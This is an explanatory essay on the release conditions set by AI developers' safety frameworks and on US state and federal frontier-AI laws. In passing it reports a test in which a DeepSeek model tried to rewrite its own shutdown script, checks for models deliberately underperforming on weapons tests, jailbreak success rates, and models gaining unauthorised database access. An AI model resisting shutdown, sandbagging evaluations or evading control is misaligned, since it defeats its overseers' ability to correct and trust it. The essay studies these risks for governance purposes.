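Google has since published its evidence sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025, the same month as the model's card. Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon at first. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding the model from the public for the time being. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced. The framework allows staged releases, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one, but it does not require them.

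Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) combines the safeguards, the risk assessment and the conclusions. For each kind of misuse, Google describes the threats, compares the model with the critical level, covers independent external testing and draws a conclusion. For weapons, it also considers whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. In a separate part, it examines how well the safeguards against misuse cover dangerous requests and withstand attempts to get round them.

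Under the framework, some of these conclusions settle part of the release decision. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated. If that is right, Argon has not reached the research acceleration level and needs no extra safeguards on that account. But the level requires progress to accelerate "substantially", which Google DeepMind does not quantify. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which outsiders can compare with their own estimates.

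*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published on 28 October, introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, with entries up to 5 November, included the older Argon but not Carbon. Google may still have assessed Carbon, and may have published its evidence elsewhere. If Carbon shares Argon's underlying training run, Google DeepMind could also treat it as a version of the same model. The company would then need a new full assessment only if it believed that Carbon's extra capability could undermine its earlier reasoning. Given the marked improvement in cyber capability, that seems likely enough to deserve a public explanation.

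### What a single process gains and loses

Combining the release decision with the risk assessment saves work because Google DeepMind collects one body of evidence and does not have to maintain separate release rules that could become inconsistent with its tests. If an incident changes the argument in a safety case, the revised case goes back to the governance function that approved the deployment. A separate condition would add little for a model below every level, because the test results already determine the decision.

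The combined process makes it hard to tell when Google DeepMind would hold back a model that has reached a level. The company describes when it would accept a risk but does not list the circumstances in which it would refuse. Its strictest rule is procedural and allows deployment only after approval. It also writes that it may choose the specific safeguards once a model reaches a level. This is reasonable for dangers that nobody yet understands well, but the company may then decide how much protection is enough when it already has a finished model to sell.

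An outside test of another new model, Gemini 4 Neon, illustrates the problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards at 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological weapons. The chemical weapons figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4 per cent. Neon's safeguards are evidently weaker on this test, but the framework gives no number for deciding whether they are too weak for release.

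A separate release condition would not necessarily be clearer. OpenAI has one, and its phrase "sufficiently minimize" is no more exact than Google DeepMind's "acceptable". Google DeepMind could also keep its single process and add a precise limit to the fifth step, such as xAI's 2025 cap on answers to restricted questions. But the first draft of the European Code required companies to list their conditions for not proceeding, so they would have had to describe at least one situation in which they would stop, while Google DeepMind can complete all five steps without describing any.

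## Open-weight models: conditions for a release that cannot be undone

A vague condition does less damage if the developer can correct a bad decision later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its filters, ban abusive customers or withdraw the model. It loses these powers if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and change it.

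### What is left once the weights are public

Classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights get the model without them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time in a test with the provider's filters on, and 40 per cent of the time without them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, had commissioned the test from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

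Refusal training remains in a released model because it changes the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails "trivial to remove" from open-weight models. It also reports that, after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

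Conditions about protecting the weights from theft also lose their purpose, since nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download.

A condition for open release must depend on what the model can do after other people have modified it. To find out, a developer would switch off the filters, train away the refusals, train the model on material from the dangerous field being assessed, give it good tools, and then measure its abilities. Even this may understate the danger, because people will keep improving their tools and training methods for years after the release, so an open-weight model needs a wider safety margin than a closed one.

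### Meta: the same thresholds, a harder test

Meta, which refused to sign the European Code, sets out its release conditions in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Version 2, dated 7 April 2026, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model.

Meta divides its process into three stages. In the first, "anticipate", it estimates what a new model will be able to do, plans how to release it and picks comparable models to measure it against. Experts also work out threat scenarios, such as a small group with moderate skills making a known biological weapon. In the second, "evaluate and mitigate", Meta tests the model, typically before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it one of three risk levels, and staff add the safeguards required at that level. In the third, "decide", staff estimate the residual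 risk, and one of the two executives approves the deployment or asks for more tests or safeguards.

| Level before safeguards | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
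| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | The same condition for deployment; continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor", and uniquely enables it if it is "an essential controlling factor".

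The levels are the same for open and closed releases, but the tests differ. For a closed release, Meta considers attackers who can reach the model only through its interface and try to bypass its refusals with prompts. For an open release, it also considers attackers who retrain the model. Before publishing weights, Meta trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta could therefore find a model acceptable to host on its own servers but not to release for download.

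Meta's hacking tests, for example, begin with simple challenges that have a single target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it as planned until it has run harder tests. One result that would confirm the High rating is breaking into a realistic company network, from start to finish, without setting off an alarm. If a model solved 70 per cent of the simple challenges with good tools and 80 per cent after further training, Meta could offer it as a closed product without the harder tests but would have to run them before publishing the weights.

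The biology criteria fit open release less well. Meta would require a model above the moderate level to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological questions, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical attacks. A refusal rate measured on the original weights is nearly worthless once someone has trained the refusals away, and Meta gives no rate that has to survive retraining. If Meta's staff strictly apply the rule about attackers who retrain the model, it would probably amount to a ban on open release of models rated High in biology with today's methods, though Meta does not call it one.

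In the 2025 version, the measure was "Stop" for a Critical model and "Do not release" for a High one. These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also changed the main standard for reaching these levels from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", which is easier to meet. More models should therefore trigger a condition, but the first step is no longer to stop development or withhold release. Meta added loss of control as a field, named the executives who decide, and promised to publish a report with each frontier model release, open or closed.

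The new wording matters more for closed models, where Meta can choose from many safeguards. For open-weight models, a promise to deploy only with safeguards that work is still demanding, provided that Meta tests them against retraining.

### DeepSeek: comparison first, red lines second

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). Users had saved copies, so its contents are known, but it is uncertain whether DeepSeek still stands by this version.

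DeepSeek approves online services and downloadable weights separately. It assesses each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned type of release can make the risk acceptable. It tests every candidate for open release a second time without the filters.

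DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and places it in a tier. It does this separately for each danger, because a model with mediocre overall scores may still be among the best at hacking.

A model in tier L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after an ordinary assessment. A model in tier L2 equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to certain red lines. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three further conditions. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must also explicitly approve the release.

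Tier L3 is for models that match or exceed the most capable closed models. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red lines, and this margin is documented internally. The committee must approve these releases too.

The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, there are five kinds, each describing a danger by the setting where people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible. They give DeepSeek a standard that does not depend on what its competitors have released.

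It is hard to tell how strict this standard is in practice. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. The company does promise to give a summary of the test results and its reasons for release in each model card, the document that accompanies a model. Outsiders would therefore learn that DeepSeek had found a margin, but perhaps not how wide it was. If the margin turned out to be too narrow, DeepSeek could tighten the safeguards on a closed model, but not on weights it had already published.

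The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek also keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, but people with an interest in a launch still sit on the committee that approves it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep their self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

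The rule for L3 has attracted the most attention but may seldom apply. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. While that gap lasts, a leading DeepSeek model will usually be in L2, unless it is exceptionally good in one dangerous field. The reported conditions for L2 include the red-line analysis but do not expressly require a safety margin. However, DeepSeek has a general rule against releasing any model whose residual risk it finds unacceptable. It can then pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

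### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a safeguard without a stated condition

Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had already tried to remove a dangerous ability. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

This kind of safeguard suits open weights because the model has learned less about attacking computers, so there is no filter to switch off or refusal to train away. But a model that is good at programming can work out much of what it was never taught. Someone could also retrain it on hacking material, since a lot of that is public. The score after such retraining would measure the protection better than the score at release.

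The removal seems to have been Moonshot's own choice, as no published condition appears to have required it. Moonshot was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR listed in December 2025, and no Chinese company had signed the European Code by September 2026. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk may apply if Moonshot offers the model in the EU, but it does not prescribe this safeguard. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have since announced that they too will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models.

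Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a lower score that it could have avoided. Without an acceptance criterion, though, nobody can say whether the new score was low enough. A company with a criterion might have stopped at the same score, removed more material, or kept the weights private. Under DeepSeek's policy, published six weeks after the announcement, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall in L2 if it matched the strongest open-weight model at hacking but not the strongest closed models. L2 would at least require a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

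### Judging a release by the risk it adds

DeepSeek's lowest tier is based on the idea that a release matters only for the risk it adds. Let R(S) be the risk of serious harm when people can download the models in the set S. The added risk of a new model m is then R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S). If a criminal can already download a better hacking model, this difference is close to zero, and withholding the new model would prevent almost no harm. It would also sacrifice the benefits of open weights, which DeepSeek argues speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, keep users' data on their own machines and help defenders build security tools.

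The argument is sound if the existing model is also downloadable, about as cheap to run and as easy to retrain. A closed model with similar abilities is not a fair comparison, because it comes with filters and monitoring. A new model that is slightly weaker but runs on a laptop could enable hacking by people who cannot afford to run the existing one. DeepSeek's tiers, as reported, compare only abilities, so such a model would still be in L1.

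The usual objection is the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe, in which small increases in risk accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of a serious cyberattack by 5 per cent, the risk rises by about 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). This can happen with closed models too, but their developers can withdraw them or add safeguards to bring the risk back down. Nobody can remove a model from the set S once its weights are public, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next one.

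DeepSeek's tiers could move as better models are released, without any model becoming less useful to a criminal. If the best open-weight model solves 60 of the 200 hacking challenges in a test and the best closed model solves 90, a DeepSeek model that solves 75 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek has released it, a model that solves 74 is in L1 and needs neither that approval nor a red-line analysis. If the best closed model later solves 150, a new DeepSeek model that solves 95 is in L2, though it would have been in L3 before.

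Letting the lines move is partly defensible because companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their software. By the time an open-weight model catches up, many of the flaws it could exploit may be gone. This works only if companies repair the flaws quickly, and it applies poorly to biology, where a defence such as a new vaccine can take years to reach people.

DeepSeek has two protections against accumulation. Its red lines do not move when competitors release something stronger, although the analysis does not cover a model in L1. DeepSeek also records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a model when it estimates risk, as 程 notes. That is more than most developers promise. The reported rules do not explain what happens in the case that matters here, when the marginal contribution is small and the cumulative one is large.

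Meta goes further by fixing part of the baseline. Its framework covers an outcome only if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Its main hacking scenarios likewise compare the cost of an attack with the cost in a world without frontier AI. A competitor's open-weight model therefore doesn't automatically make Meta's model look harmless. Meta still uses other companies' models for comparison and takes their test results and incidents into account when it estimates residual risk.

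The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a developer may have to withhold a model even though an equally dangerous one is already available. This drawback is smaller than it looks, because the existing model reduces the added benefits of a release as well as the added risks. Researchers and defenders can already use the existing model, so a second one mostly gives them a lower price or more choice. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds should also count only the benefit it adds.

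## American law: publishing conditions rather than setting them

Meta and the other developers wrote the conditions in their own frameworks. California has made such conditions legally binding without deciding what they should be. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek a fine if they don't. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank.

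### The ban that California did not enact

California nearly adopted a stricter rule. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their models and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits, before release. The bill would also have prohibited anyone from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers.

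Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a policy that dealt with the shortage of evidence about the risks. According to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he convened a working group to devise one. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53. It lets a court consider whether a developer followed its own rules and told the truth about them, whereas SB 1047 would have let it consider whether the release itself was unreasonably dangerous.

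### Which developers and dangers the law covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, reproduces the full text. The text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. They are a large frontier developer if their corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

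Only large developers have to publish a framework, and the clause on civil penalties names only them. A start-up with little revenue and a very capable model would have to publish some basic facts about the model and could not make materially false statements about its risks, but it would not have to set any conditions for releasing it. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

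The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
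- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because the criminal is supervising the model. Yet most developers' frameworks treat help for human hackers as a central danger.

The definition is stricter about baselines. It excludes information only if people can already find it in a similar form somewhere other than in a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers. Meta's framework has a similar rule.

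### What the framework must describe

A large developer must describe its approach to ten matters, three of which directly concern release: how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The other seven include outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around its oversight systems.

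In each case, the company must describe its approach. Suppose a company writes that a model crosses its cyber threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It adds that staff will then apply safeguards, a committee will review the evidence, and the chief executive will decide whether to release the model. This description arguably covers all three matters, but the company has not specified what the committee must find or which result would stop the release. SB 53 requires a review before the decision but does not require an acceptance criterion, which signatories of the European Code must set.

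### What developers publish with a new model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can include this information in a system card or model card.

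This deadline is one of the law's clearer gains. Google had published no safety report when it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview would probably count as deployment, so a large developer that repeated Google's delay with a model above the computing threshold would risk a fine.

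The report is only a summary. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The state does not see the report in advance or approve the release.

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models in internal use. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so state officials may learn about dangers that the public doesn't know about.

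### How a company's own rule becomes binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If it breaks the framework, only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

Suppose a company promises to release a model only if skilled testers cannot get working attack code past its filters in 100 hours. A tester succeeds after 60 hours, and the company releases the model anyway. The attorney general would only have to prove that the company broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous. Now suppose a second company promises to release a model only if the risk is "acceptable", and releases it after the same test result. To win a case against this company, the attorney general would have to show that it never really judged the risk acceptable, or that it skipped a step it had promised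 to take. Probably only the first company would be penalized, even though both released a model after the same test result.

The attorney general would also have to learn of the 60-hour result. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, including by breaking its framework. SB 53 bars the company from retaliating against them.

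A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that expects to earn far more than that by launching a month early would hardly change its plans to avoid one fine. The lawsuit itself may be a greater deterrent, since it could make internal test results public.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague conditions. A developer that replaces a numerical limit with the word "acceptable" can still satisfy the law if it describes its approach, and is much harder to sue. Because the fine is small, both this incentive and the law's deterrent effect are limited. A company may also keep exact conditions because customers, staff or other governments value them.

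The law's ban on false statements limits vagueness a little. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks or how it manages them, whether in its framework, a blog post or an interview. A company therefore cannot publish a weak framework and then tell the press about stronger protections that don't exist. An incorrect statement is lawful, however, if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

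Developers can also rewrite a condition that has become inconvenient. A company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification, and the law does not expressly stop it from relying on the new wording in the meantime. It could apparently relax a condition, release a model and only then disclose the change, although its transparency report would have to summarise what it had done to follow the framework. California could close this gap by making changes take effect only once the company has published them.

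Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that the law ensures that companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly". That seems a fair description of its effect. Zhu found that developers often weaken their commitments. A company can still do this in a framework that SB 53 covers, but it must now give a reason. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published its reasons at length. SB 53 would have required little more, even if the promise had been in the framework the law covers.

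### New York removes its own limit

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In that version, the state itself set a condition for release, because a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law removes the ban and the duty to hire an independent auditor every year. Another law firm, Davis Polk, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the ban will never apply to any release.

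| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue | Computing power | Revenue |
| State limit on the risk of a release | None | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Not compared here | Yes |

Under the dropped ban, someone other than the developer would have made the final decision on whether a risk was tolerable. The ban's term "unreasonable" is no more exact than the "acceptable" that developers use, and a company could not have known before a release how a court would read it. Cautious companies might have held back useful models, and bolder ones might have paid lawyers to write persuasive justifications. But courts already apply standards of reasonableness to many other dangerous activities.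 Under the amended act, New York leaves the level of tolerable risk to the companies, as California does.

A specialised office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The office and the state's attorney general will each enforce some of the act's duties against large developers.

### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it on 10 November 2026. The title describes the law's design, in which California trusts companies to devise their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

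The study defends this design by pointing to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. On this view, the lack of a state condition for release is a deliberate first stage. But the second stage may come too late, and the study itself observes that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

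Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that California has to make early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for release conditions. If officials accept general descriptions, companies will seldom be found in breach of their frameworks, but requiring specifics will give companies more promises to keep and more reason to make each one modest.

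The study also concludes that California should go beyond SB 53 by building up the organisations that can evaluate models, making sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Building up evaluators is the most urgent of these for release decisions. SB 53 does not require audits, so a public body that doubts a company's account has few independent results to compare it with.

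Three contributors to the study moved to organisations with a stake in the law after doing their work on it. One of the 13 writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Developers and their overseers both recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Two frameworks in one company

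A developer could have submitted its voluntary framework as the one California requires, but Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic uses the compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy, in which it sets out what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. The company describes much of the compliance framework as an evolution of what it already did, and the same subjects recur across its documents:

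| Subject | Where Anthropic deals with it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds or tiers | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse and sabotage | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework, Risk Reports |
| Protection of the weights | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Test results for a particular model | System cards, Risk Reports |
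| Risks from models in internal use | Risk Reports, confidential summaries for California |

The compliance framework, however, covers cyber offence and nuclear and radiological threats, for which the current Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate capability thresholds. Only the policy contains recommendations to the whole industry and the commitments to delay a highly capable model.

OpenAI likewise has both a Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework. The figures for severe harm in the Frontier Governance Framework closely follow the definition in SB 53.

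A company that keeps two documents is under less pressure to weaken its promises, because it can put ambitious conditions in the voluntary one and only what it is sure to fulfil in the one it uses to comply with SB 53. But the law's duty to comply then probably doesn't cover the ambitious conditions. The attorney general might dispute this, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary safety policy could fit that description. Anthropic has made its own view clear by naming the document it uses for compliance. In either document, a company must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

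Much of the work can serve several jurisdictions. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists them, the seven basic facts New York requires in a release report are the same as California's, and the deadline is the same. Both states also require large developers to add summaries of their risk assessments. One system card could therefore satisfy both laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment should ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states. Both states can also accept a federal standard in place of their own rules on reporting incidents. In California, this option does not cover the framework or the release report.

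### Three federal proposals

Congress has not set a condition for release. The Trump administration relies on an accord with the leading developers that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Officials have still stopped models. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Using an export law this way may stop a dangerous model, but developers don't learn in advance what the government will allow.

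By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who sets the condition and who tests whether a model meets it:

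| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is closest to California's approach. The July 2026 version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this version left the decision to release a seriously threatening model with its developer. That is largely right, because a power to intervene in emergencies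 doesn't give developers a standard to meet in ordinary cases.

The July version would have set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could have cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53 if a court counted it as one violation. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

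The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer could still apply its own conditions, but meeting them would no longer be enough for release. The system's strictness would depend on the standard officials used to grant approval.

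The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in replacing the developer's judgement. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

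Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" when they published an outline of it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, who wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

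As in aviation, a regulator would set the limit instead of the manufacturer. Officials would lack accident records, just as the companies do, but they would not profit from the release. The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, developers would continue to set most of their own conditions.

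## How outsiders check whether the conditions were met

Outsiders currently see mostly what a developer chooses to show them, and how much they can conclude from it depends on the question they are trying to answer. If the SAFE AI Act became law, government evaluators would test models inside the companies before release.

An outsider can ask four things about a release:

| Question | How to answer it | What the outsider needs |
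|---|---|---|
| Did the company run its tests properly? | Review the test records or repeat some tests | Logs, prompts, scoring rules and the version tested |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Test its abilities independently | A version that rarely refuses, good tools and time |
| Do the safeguards work? | Attack them | The model with its safeguards on, and ideally details of their design |
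| Did the company follow its own rule? | Audit or investigate the decision | Internal records, and staff who are free to talk |

A company can assess risks well without meeting its release conditions, and vice versa. It might test its model carefully, learn that the safeguards fail and release it anyway. Another company might do exactly what it promised but use testers too inexperienced to find the weaknesses.

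Outsiders mostly study thresholds and safeguards, because they can do so with access to the model alone. To check the tests or the release decision, they need the company's records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no mention of any independent review of how nine leading companies had evaluated their flagship models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to such a review, but METR published them when the models were already in use.

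From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties concerning its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would be less useful if the company had promised only vague or easy tests.

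### What evaluators get before a release

The institute asked companies what access they give outside testers. Four Western developers described at least part of their arrangements, in their answers or in the documents they publish with their models:

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | A version without refusal training or filters | A version without the filters relevant to the tester's field | An unreleased version, including its full reasoning | A version without refusal training or filters |
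| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication of results from before release | By evaluators after OpenAI's review, or by OpenAI | Summary by Google DeepMind | By evaluators after Anthropic's review, or summary by Anthropic | Summary by Meta |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

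Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered that it had commissioned no outside testing. The researchers found no public mention of outside testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Two or three weeks is enough to run existing tests, but it is tight for an evaluator who has to adapt tools to an unfamiliar model. A rushed test is more likely to miss an ability than to wrongly find one, so a reassuring result from a short test calls for a wider safety margin. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also limit how many requests evaluators can send, although the limits are higher than for ordinary customers.

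Outsiders may test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, but did not mention them in the model card. Such small changes probably rarely matter, but outsiders cannot judge this unless they know about them.

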